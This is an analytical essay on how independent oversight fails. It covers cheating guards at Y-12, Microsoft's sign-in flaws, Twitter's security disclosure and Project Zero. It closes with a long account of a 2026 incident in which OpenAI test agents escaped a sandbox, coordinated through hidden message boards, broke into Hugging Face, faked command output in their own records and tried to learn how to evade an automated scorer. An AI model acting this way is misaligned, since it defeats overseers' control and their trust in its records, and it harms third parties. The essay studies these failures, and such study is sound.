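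Hotlines are therefore most useful for flaws that someone has already recognised, such as the gaps at MORSECORP. Finding unnoticed flaws takes people with the time, skill and access to look for them.

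## Cases from nuclear sites and software companies

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores highly enriched uranium. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012, so it could afford people with the time, skill and access to look for flaws. Official reports had rated the site's security highly since at least 2010, but in July 2012 three peace activists cut through its fences and reached the wall of the uranium store.

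### Y-12 and its guards

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns Y-12 and pays contractors to run and guard it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a branch of the department, supervises the contractors. In 2003 the guards worked for Wackenhut Services, which also helped plan the drills that tested them.

Live drills cost between $50,000 and $85,000 each, so the site simulated most attacks on a computer and checked only some of the results with real people. Before a drill on June 26, 2003, the simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four mock attacks, but the guards won all four. The site's federal manager thought this was too good to be true and asked the department's inspector general for help.

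*Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2004) found that two of the guards had watched the computer simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. Both denied that this had affected what they did. The inspectors watched the simulations and saw that certain early events would reveal which attack was under way. They concluded that the results were tainted and that nobody should rely on them. The manager had become suspicious only because he could compare the guards' four wins with a prediction from another method, without which the wins would have looked like evidence of good security.

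The inspectors also heard that guards had been cheating since the mid-1980s. Several current and former guards said managers had told them in advance which building and wall the mock attackers would target. Others said guards had disabled the sensors that register simulated shots, either by removing the batteries or by smearing mud or Vaseline on the sensors. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* attributes such testimony to more than 30 officers, but the inspectors interviewed that many in total, and only some of them made these claims.

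The inspectors found the older allegations compelling but had no documents to support or refute them. Two employees named by witnesses denied leaking anything. They said Wackenhut trained guards on the site's most vulnerable areas, which the drills also targeted, so ordinary training could look like a leak. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the 2003 incident than for two decades of cheating. Even for 2003, nobody can know whether the guards would have won anyway. The Vindicator reports that the plant rated Wackenhut's work "outstanding" for the period through July 2003 and paid it $2.2 million in award fees.

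#### The 2012 intrusion

Activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, entered the Y-12 nuclear site before dawn on July 28, 2012. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how the guards responded. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another had the intruders on his camera but didn't notice them. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance workers. The first officer to arrive noticed the activists only when they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

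A fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Part of another device had also failed, and nobody knew when, because the people testing it had checked only that it was sending a feed. If that part had been working, the guards would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the security zone.

None of this had reached the reports that senior officials read. The contractors assessed their own performance, and the federal site office used those assessments to write favourable quarterly reports for NNSA's security chief. NNSA then analysed the quarterly reports and gave the contractors high ratings. The apparent layers of review all relied on the same self-assessments.

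Contractor and federal officials received a daily list of the broken equipment, but nobody worked out what the failures meant in combination. Federal officials said that under NNSA's system for supervising contractors, they could no longer press for repairs if the contractor had identified each fault and put a substitute in place, such as sending a guard to look. One also said he had been told not to report on how the contractors did their work.

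In *Nuclear Security* (2013), Inspector General Gregory Friedman told Congress that NNSA had required contractors to assess themselves since 2007, an approach site officials called "eyes on, hands off". He found that these assessments hadn't been effective at identifying weaknesses, and concluded that the department might not be justified in relying on them unless federal staff did more to check the contractors' claims.

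But an independent review had missed the danger too. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, the department's oversight office, then called the Office of Health, Safety and Security, had found that Y-12's systems were highly likely to detect intruders. The office had no part in running the site. The inspector general didn't dispute the finding but pointed out that the review had covered only the alarm system. The alarms did work that night, and the failure was mostly in how people responded.

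The case is good evidence that the favourable reports were wrong about the outer defences. It can't show that thieves could have stolen uranium, because the activists didn't try to enter the building.

#### The leaked test

A month after the intrusion, the oversight office sent inspectors to Y-12. On the night of August 29, an inspector riding in a patrol vehicle found a copy of the written test that guards were due to take the next day.

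The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12 National* (2012) traces how a security test reached the guards who were supposed to take it. The oversight office had emailed the test to the site's main contractor to check that the questions suited Y-12. The contractor forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, and within days supervisors were sharing it, with the answers, with those guards. They said they had mistaken it for a training aid, although it was clearly marked as a test. One officer warned in the email he sent with it that "it would not be a good idea" for guards to have the questions on them during an audit. He later said he had only meant that the material was sensitive.

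The inspector general had no direct evidence of intent to cheat but doubted the guards' explanation. NNSA blamed one contractor official for misusing the test. The inspector general thought the underlying cause was that federal officials often didn't know enough about the guards' work to check the questions, which was the only reason the oversight office had sent the test to the contractor. An outside reviewer who needs the builders' help to write a test has to show them at least part of it.

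#### What the oversight office changed

In *Statement of Hon. Daniel B. Poneman* (2013), the Deputy Energy Secretary told Congress that the oversight office had added tests given with little or no notice. It was also inspecting every site that held the most sensitive nuclear material. These inspections included mock attacks, and the office planned to finish them by October 2013. A task force under Brigadier General Sandra Finan had found the National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA's) old assessment model "biased against criticism". NNSA was replacing it with three levels of assessment: the contractor's own assessment, a check by NNSA's security chief, and independent oversight. For written tests, the oversight office began using emails that recipients couldn't forward.

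The U.S. Department of Energy split up its Office of Health, Safety and Security in 2014 and gave the oversight work to a new Office of Enterprise Assessments. A list on the department's website shows seven limited-notice tests at Y-12 between November 2015 and May 2024, so the practice continued long after the 2012 break-in there. Outsiders can see that the tests took place but usually not how the guards performed. Even the earlier office's own review of the break-in came out only after a freedom of information request, and heavily redacted, according to ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014).

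New rules may undo some of these changes. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Program* (2026), an order approved on August 5, bars the office from duplicating "any effort which is subject to Contractor Assurance Systems", the systems through which contractors assess themselves. The office must also avoid topics that a site has assessed in the past 12 months or plans to assess in the next 12.

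The effect depends on how officials read the order, because it also requires the office to evaluate those contractor systems. The order still allows unannounced tests, and where an earlier assessment exists, the office may look into "material concerns" about its adequacy. But the contractors' assessments at Y-12 before July 2012 raised no concerns. On a strict reading, the office would have needed a reason to doubt those assessments before it could investigate whether they were adequate.

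The order also weakens the checks on repairs. The previous version, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Program* (2015), required the office to follow up on selected findings and confirm that the fixes worked. The new one drops that duty and lets the office comment on a repair plan only when the responsible manager asks it to. But the new order makes the office more independent in one respect, because it again reports directly to the Secretary's office. An amendment in January 2026 had placed it under the department's Office of Management.

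There is a reasonable case for avoiding repeat inspections. Every visit takes up working time at the sites, and the DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025) describes "significantly reduced federal staffing". The office still issued 64 oversight reports that year. It judged that sites generally protected their nuclear material properly but didn't always identify and communicate security risks.

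The saving is worthwhile only if the contractors' assessments are reliable. Three weeks after the new order, GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) reported on contractors' assurance systems at three nuclear clean-up sites. Federal field offices had declared two of the systems effective without defining what "effective" meant. At one of those two sites, Hanford in Washington state, the contractor itself found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented nearly 40% of a sample of its most serious issues. The audit doesn't show that contractors now overrate their security, because most of the problems concerned safety and Y-12 wasn't among the sites.

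### Microsoft and the sign-in flaw

Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services let an organisation's staff sign in once to use many programs. A server on the organisation's premises confirmed each person's identity and signed a digital token, and cloud services trusted the signature. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2024 that Microsoft engineer Andrew Harris had found a weakness in this system in 2016 while investigating an attack on a large technology company. An intruder who stole the signing key from the server could forge a token for anyone in the organisation and read their cloud files, leaving few traces.

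Harris took the problem to the Microsoft team that handles reports of security flaws, and then to the product's managers. The security team decided it wasn't a vulnerability needing an immediate fix, because an attacker would first have to break into the customer's server. According to CPO Magazine, Harris claims that commercial reasons mattered too, and that a product leader told him a public fix would shake customers' confidence while Microsoft was bidding for a large government cloud contract. The company was working on a longer-term solution instead.

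Outside researchers at the security company CyberArk published the same attack method in 2017. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020, and within months US officials confirmed that Russian hackers had broken into several federal agencies, in many cases through software from SolarWinds. ProPublica reports that the hackers used the weakness Harris had identified to take data from victims including NNSA, the agency responsible for Y-12.

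Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2021 that the hackers had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service, as quoted in ProPublica's *The Big Story* (2024). Whether that was true depends on whether forging tokens with a stolen key counts as a vulnerability or only as a consequence of the customer losing its key. The security team had made the same distinction when it turned Harris down. Microsoft told ProPublica that its assessment of the issue had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus.

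Harris's case can't prove that a fix would have stopped the hackers, who were already inside their victims' networks and might have found another route to the cloud. It is also weak evidence about the managers' motives. ProPublica backed up his account with interviews of former colleagues, but the most damaging claims are about what managers told him in private. An official investigation might have settled some of this. President Biden had ordered the new Cyber Safety Review Board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, but it studied a different flaw instead.

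#### The board and the stolen key

The Cyber Safety Review Board brought together officials and private security experts to investigate major cyber incidents. In April 2024 it published its report on another attack on Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had broken into Exchange Online, the company's cloud email service, in 2023 and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

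The hackers had forged their tokens with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired before the intrusion. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a large outage. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the hackers use it to open business and government accounts. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using detailed activity logs that it paid extra for.

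Microsoft investigated its own system and said in September 2023 that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It said the hackers had then taken the key from an engineer's account. In November the company told the board that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It did not correct the explanation published on its website until March 12, 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it planned to.

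By then Microsoft had considered 46 theories about the intrusion and still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. That was no disgrace in itself, as the evidence may no longer have existed. The problem was that for four months customers were reading an explanation Microsoft knew it couldn't support, and they might have concluded that the company had found and closed the leak.

The board concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Smith told a congressional committee in June 2024 that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. But the board had no power to demand documents and relied on the company's cooperation. It learned from Microsoft that the explanation was wrong, and its main contribution on this point was to keep asking until the company told the public as well. The board couldn't establish how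 the hackers had stolen the key either, so its report can't show whether the same method would still work.

In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were investigating Chinese break-ins at US telephone companies. The dismissals ended the inquiry, which none of those companies had commissioned.

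#### A cloud approved without the diagrams

In 2026 ProPublica described how the federal cloud programme FedRAMP had reviewed another Microsoft product, Government Community Cloud High, which agencies and military contractors use for sensitive information. In 2020 FedRAMP asked Microsoft for detailed diagrams showing how the service encrypted data in transit. Over the next four years, Microsoft supplied only part of what the reviewers wanted.

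ProPublica reports that the outside assessors, whom Microsoft paid, told FedRAMP privately that they hadn't been able to get complete information from the company. By late 2024 FedRAMP's own reviewers had written that they weren't confident they could judge the system's security. FedRAMP approved it anyway, largely because so much of the government was already using it, and warned agencies about the unknowns. Microsoft says it stands by the product and the steps it took to meet the requirements.

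The reviewers had the independence that Microsoft's own security team lacked, but it didn't help them much, because they couldn't see the evidence and could no longer realistically refuse approval. Agencies had been allowed to adopt the service during the review, and each adoption made a refusal more disruptive. The missing diagrams don't prove that the cloud was insecure, since it might have had excellent encryption and poor paperwork.

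### Peiter Zatko at Twitter

Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who uses the name Mudge, as its head of security in November 2020. A few months earlier, a group of young hackers had tricked employees into giving them access to internal tools and had taken over the accounts of Barack Obama and other famous people. New York's financial regulator investigated and found that Twitter had had no chief information security officer for the seven months before the attack.

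Other people had built most of the systems Zatko reviewed, so he had little reason to defend them. But he was responsible for much of the company's security for over a year, so when he blamed earlier neglect and uncooperative executives, he was also explaining his own results. Twitter dismissed him in January 2022. In July he sent a long disclosure to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and news outlets reported it in August.

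He alleged that about half of Twitter's roughly 7,000 full-time employees had wide access to its live systems and to sensitive information about users. He also accused executives of misleading the board. By his account, directors learned from one presentation that 92% of employees' computers had security software, but not that the software was reporting serious problems on about a third of them. If so, the presentation would have misled directors about security even though the 92% figure was accurate.

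Twitter called the disclosure "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies" and said it had dismissed Zatko for ineffective leadership and poor performance. A person familiar with his time at the company told CNN that Twitter had investigated several of his claims around the time he left and found them unpersuasive. The company didn't publish that investigation.

The two sides' dispute over access was partly a matter of judgement. Twitter said that engineers and product staff could use the live systems if they had a specific business reason, and that departments such as finance and sales couldn't. Several thousand people might have met that requirement, but nobody has published a count.

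A federal jury found in August 2022 that a former Twitter manager had acted as an agent of Saudi Arabia. In 2014 and 2015, he had looked up information about users. The verdict shows that insiders were a real danger, but it concerns access he had years before Zatko arrived, so it can't confirm what Zatko said about 2021.

The courts never tested Zatko's main claims. Twitter had reportedly agreed in June 2022 to pay him about $7 million in a settlement over lost pay, which left him free to go to regulators and Congress. Elon Musk was trying to get out of buying the company and won permission to use the disclosure in his lawsuit. He completed the purchase in October, before the trial. Neither the SEC nor the FTC has published a finding on whether Zatko was right about access. It may be too late to find out, because Musk soon dismissed about half the staff and changed many of the systems.

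### Google's Project Zero

Google's Project Zero, a team of researchers started in 2014, looks for unknown security flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It reports each flaw privately to the company that makes the software, which has 90 days to fix it. If the company misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details. A company that has nearly finished a fix can get up to 14 more days, but the deadline is only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

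Google's products get the same deadlines. In 2022 Project Zero published figures for the flaws it had reported between 2019 and 2021, which include these three companies:

| Company | Flaws | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed in the extra 14 days | Fixed later or not at all | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 73 | 7 | 4 | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 61 | 15 | 4 | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 53 | 2 | 1 | 44 |

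Project Zero's finding that its employer, Google, fixed flaws faster than Apple or Microsoft invites suspicion, but anyone can recalculate the figures from the team's public, dated record of the flaws. Apple and Microsoft also have good reason to look for favouritism, and would have been keen to point it out if the team had quietly given Google longer. Microsoft complained publicly in January 2015 when Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before the fix was due.

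The team has also published findings that embarrassed Google. In late September 2019 it told the makers of Android, Google's phone software, about a flaw that it believed attackers were already using. It published the details seven days later, before Google had fixed its own affected Pixel phones. Within two weeks Grant Hernandez, a doctoral student at the University of Florida who had no connection with the team, had used the published details to take full control of a Pixel 2. His attack confirmed that the flaw was real and serious.

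In November 2022 Project Zero criticised Google again, along with other phone makers. The chip designer Arm had fixed several flaws in its graphics software that summer, but months later the fixes still hadn't reached Pixel phones.

Project Zero's researchers work for Google, so they would fail the SEC's test about employees. Their findings are still credible, mainly because Project Zero set and published its disclosure deadline before anyone knew whose flaw it would apply to, so a manager who wanted to hold back an awkward finding would have to break a public rule. The researchers also don't write the products they examine, and they usually include a working demonstration that other people can run.

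The figures don't measure how many flaws in Google's products Project Zero missed or never looked for. The team chooses its own targets, but Google could close it or change its rules. Google's faster average may also be partly due to how often it updates its Chrome browser, or to how easily the researchers can talk to colleagues.

The bigger limit is that most of this work concerns software Google has already released, which is why a student in Florida could check it. Nobody outside a company can check who can copy its model weights, and the company couldn't safely publish the details. A company could still adopt the deadline by promising in advance that any serious finding about access to the weights will go to the board and an outside reviewer after a set number of days, whether or not the access team has fixed the problem.

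## OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When security fails inside a company, that company usually holds all the evidence. In this case Hugging Face had its own records of the break-in, so outsiders had something to compare with OpenAI's own account.

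The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which use tools and work for long periods without a person directing them. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. There are 198 tasks that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's own runs, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left one another messages in a shared software store and found a way onto the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran commands on Hugging Face's live servers and copied four of its private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

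### What staff noticed before the attack

In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI gave dates for the warning signs and for what its staff did about them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed this, and saw an agent using a message board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
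| July 4–5 | The software store crashed | Responders found that someone had administrator control of it, and took it offline |
| July 5–7 | | Staff rebuilt the store with tighter restrictions and restarted the tests |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No response reported |
| July 11–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face | No response reported |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
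| July 19–20 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about different activity | Staff stopped the tests and linked the attack to OpenAI's models |

People inside OpenAI spotted the problem twice before the attack. The responders on June 27 knew that agents were using the store both to exchange messages and as a route through the network. But when other responders dealt with the crash eight days later, that finding hadn't reached the people who needed it. OpenAI says the message board was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Someone who knew about the first board might have asked whether agents could build another in the rebuilt store. Agents did so within two days of the restart.

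Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company knew in late May that its models were getting onto the internet. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that one team knew. The distinction may not reassure customers, but it affects what the company needs to fix. A company that ignores a warning needs different managers or incentives, while one that fails to pass a warning on needs a rule about who must be told.

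OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue. They may have thought the test was working as planned, because it was supposed to make models hack things and scanning a network could be part of that. This would resemble the mistake NASA's engineers made when they came to see damaged O-rings as normal. But this is a guess that only the people on call that day could confirm.

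The July response was better. Staff took the store offline on the day they found the compromise, and told its maker about the flaw the next day. The new restrictions seemed to hold on July 6, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. About 35 hours after the first attempt, an agent got through. A reviewer who checked the repair on July 6 could have passed it in good faith.

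### How OpenAI learned that its models were responsible

OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert on July 19 was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. While tracing that activity, responders found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that agents had stored outside OpenAI, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those keys after the break-in. It had also found the address of OpenAI's software store in its records.

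The match let OpenAI make the connection on July 20, a week after the attack had ended. By then Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on July 21. It deserves credit for contacting Hugging Face and publishing quickly, but its conclusion depended on Hugging Face having noticed the intrusion and kept good records. If the agents had attacked a company with poor logs, OpenAI's own files might have been the only evidence.

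### The company's report and its hired advisers

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI promised a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee and followed by a public report. The company's own staff then did most of the investigating. OpenAI writes that the investigation and the repairs went through its usual safety governance, the Safety Advisory Group and the committee, but doesn't say what either body concluded or whether either asked for changes.

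OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to "validate key findings". OpenAI's report doesn't list those findings or describe how CrowdStrike tested them. It also says CrowdStrike was retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers, which may let OpenAI claim legal privilege over the firm's work. Readers have only OpenAI's statement that CrowdStrike took part, so they can't tell how careful its work was or whether it disagreed with OpenAI.

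The review by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, differed because the investigators published their own findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also sets out the investigators' terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood joined them under contract.

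### The terms of the outside inquiry

The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of individual agents' actions and the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits on OpenAI's models. OpenAI let them describe the terms of the inquiry but kept the right to redact any other non-public information. It also limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

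OpenAI set the dates, from June 26 to July 13. (Some press reports give July 7 to 13, because nearly all the transcripts came from that week.) The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What reasoning did they record?
5. Did they try to hide what they did?
6. How did they work together?
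7. Did the design of the test contribute?

In July, METR had proposed questions much like the first six, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

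All seven questions are about the models or the test. The investigators had no mandate to ask about the on-call decision of June 27 or the restart on July 7, although both fell within the permitted dates. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, had already complained that describing the attack as an AI acting alone drew blame away from OpenAI. He pointed out in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that people had chosen to turn the safeguards off. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for limiting the scope, the limit had a similar effect, because outsiders examined the agents' actions while OpenAI alone examined those of its employees.

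METR had described in July what a thorough investigation would need, as The Decoder reported, so its wish list can serve as a yardstick.

| What METR wanted for a thorough inquiry | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the activity |
| Complete transcripts | A partial set at first, then nearly all the relevant ones |
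| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, as training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the research model either, because the company had shut it down, encrypted it and restricted access after the attack. That is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it also stopped anyone from testing how the model would behave in slightly different circumstances, which METR had considered important.

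### How the investigators tested their own evidence

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which its staff had chosen by searching for signs of the known steps in the intrusion. To check whether they had the right documents, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the main message board, whose contents they also had, and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the author of only three of those.

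This meant most of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the activity. The company had earlier decided against assembling a fuller set, saying it would take substantial extra time, and the investigators had agreed to go ahead with a warning about the gaps. OpenAI then collected nearly 1,200 transcripts with a broader and simpler search and invited the investigators back. They repeated the check and could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the new set, although many transcripts still lacked small stretches of activity.

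Evidence from the third visit changed the findings. Wijk and colleagues learned that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records, which nobody had established from the first set of evidence. They also worked out how the agents had organised large joint projects. A report written after the second visit would have missed the falsification without its readers being able to tell.

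A search for known signs of intrusion finds only the agents that left those signs, so an honest employee could easily assemble a misleading sample, and there is no need to suspect OpenAI of hiding anything. The investigators discovered the gap because they also had the message board, which didn't depend on OpenAI's choice of transcripts. OpenAI took the problem seriously and supplied better data. An auditor of access to model weights could use the same method by picking file accesses at random from the storage logs and checking whether each one appears in the list the access team provided.

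### Where the two reports differ

OpenAI and the investigators published their reports on the same day. OpenAI had read and commented on several drafts of the investigators' report, but the investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's. They also had no mandate to confirm the company's claims. Any disagreement between the two reports was therefore published unresolved.

One disagreement is about why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could already produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. But the agents' recorded reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the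 scorer worked. If so, the attack was more about evading a check than stealing answers, which is more worrying for a company that relies on automated monitors.

The reports also seem to conflict over the records. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, with clear evidence that an agent had faked the output of a command. All the cases they found were small and obvious trials. Both statements might be true if OpenAI counts a log as intact when it accurately records a false output, or if its monitors use different records. Neither document settles this, which matters because the outside investigators' account relies largely on those transcripts.

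The outsiders also supplied the figures on scale. They counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. They found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Both reports conclude that agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks. However, both relied mainly on automated searches, so both could have missed a subtle case.

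Much of the rest comes from OpenAI alone. Only the company could report what its staff saw in May and June, and no one else has described the events of July 19, when agents gained control of one of its cloud clusters and read 956 stored passwords and keys. OpenAI also searched its training records and found that cheating had become more common during the runs that produced the research model. These admissions are credible because they are embarrassing, as the access team's confession to surplus accounts would be. But no outsider has been able to examine what OpenAI may have missed or left out.

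OpenAI's claims about its repairs deserve more caution. The company says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. But OpenAI expanded that system after learning what the agents had done, so catching the same behaviour again is an easy test. Staff had also already received an alert in June and let the run continue. Another repair addresses that decision more directly. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI hasn't said that anyone outside the company will check whether staff follow this rule when a pause delays an important test.

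The two reports left several questions unanswered. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists some of them, including why OpenAI didn't stop the test and pause training once it discovered the message board. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises the company's report for including no reasoning from any employee. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how staff respond to such incidents. The answers would belong in that review, but the company didn't promise to publish it.

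### Access as a substitute for a fee

METR refused payment, which removes the most familiar conflict of interest. But a group that studies AI companies from the inside depends on being invited back. The investigators write in a footnote that they worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. The worry "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

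Few auditors would admit this in print. The admission helps readers judge the report, but it doesn't establish how much they should discount it. The advisers in the Pittsburgh experiments also knew they were biased but underestimated how much, so the investigators' confidence in their own conclusions is honest but limited evidence. Their conduct is better evidence. They challenged the completeness of OpenAI's data, contradicted the company on two points and listed what they hadn't been allowed to study. They also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The influence more likely softened the wording than changed the findings.

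A second weakness is that the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The three of them couldn't read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could.

The investigators found ordinary errors, such as a draft chart that left out a large amount of data. They also noticed that the model, Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Another copy of Sol did a second reading and suggested that the concern might be overstated, because other agents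 on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but said they couldn't rule out lies they had failed to detect.

This is closer to hiring a reviewer who trained with the people under review than to the leniency towards a model's own work that Khullar and colleagues measured. The investigators reply that without AI the work would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. That is fair, but it also supports allowing more time or using a different model. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked whether OpenAI had allowed the use of another company's model. A second model would have its own faults but would be less likely to share Sol's.

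### The critics and what an outsider found in May

One of those readers objected that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, and warned that using an implicated model would fail badly if models ever really conspired. Another argued that no other industry would call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the investigators again. Others thought the report was much better than having only the company's version. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the details of the attack scary and the limits of the investigation terrifying.

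The investigators defended the exercise as a precedent for future incidents. They wrote that OpenAI had been very forthcoming and had invited them back twice when they asked for more. Platformer also defended the company, pointing out that nothing had required it to publish so much. OpenAI conceded that with hindsight "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, Germany, found evidence that supported the objection to the narrow dates. It indicated that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts as early as May 13 and used them to send unusual files to Hugging Face's servers. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents had been testing the network for a way in, but found no sign of a breach. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters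 story published in The Straits Times, quotes two outside experts who agreed that the activity came from OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI's August report described the May 13 event only as an agent's attempt to find a file with somebody else's exposed access key. Researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go further. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had disclosed the event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity that Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. OpenAI had also acknowledged some other incidents involving its agents only after outsiders reported them.

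Wiedermann-Moeller thinks that catching the probing in May could have prevented the July attack. That is uncertain, because staff noticed unauthorised internet access that month and didn't stop it. His discovery is stronger evidence of the investigations' limits. OpenAI had searched its own records for weeks, and its account still seems to have been incomplete. METR and Redwood had employee-like help with transcripts but couldn't examine activity from May. Wiedermann-Moeller had no access to OpenAI and found the probing from traces it had left elsewhere. This method depends on such traces, and a thief copying weights inside a company's network might not leave any.

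### An investigator with subpoena power

After a plane crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends its own investigators, who can demand documents and testimony. In early September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a similar federal body for serious AI incidents. "As far as we know", they wrote, everyone who had examined the attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. Their article for *The Guardian*, quoted at length in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, also proposes limits. The body would investigate only incidents that met clear criteria, and each investigation would cover only the incident that prompted it. The law would protect some confidential information, and a single agency would take the lead so that companies didn't face several inquiries at once.

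Such a body could have questioned the on-call staff about June 27 and the managers about the restart. It could have ordered OpenAI to preserve records from the first day, and chosen for itself which transcripts to review. It could also have studied how the attack began without worrying about whether OpenAI would invite it back. More skill or determination would not have let METR and Redwood do these things in their inquiry.

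Even with legal powers, the investigators would need to make sense of thousands of enormous transcripts, which is partly why Arnold and Llerena want the agency to work with specialists such as METR. The proposed limits could also cause trouble, because an inquiry restricted to "the incident" might face the same argument over whether what happened in May was part of it. Nothing in May would obviously have met a threshold for opening an inquiry, so the agency would probably have arrived after the damage.

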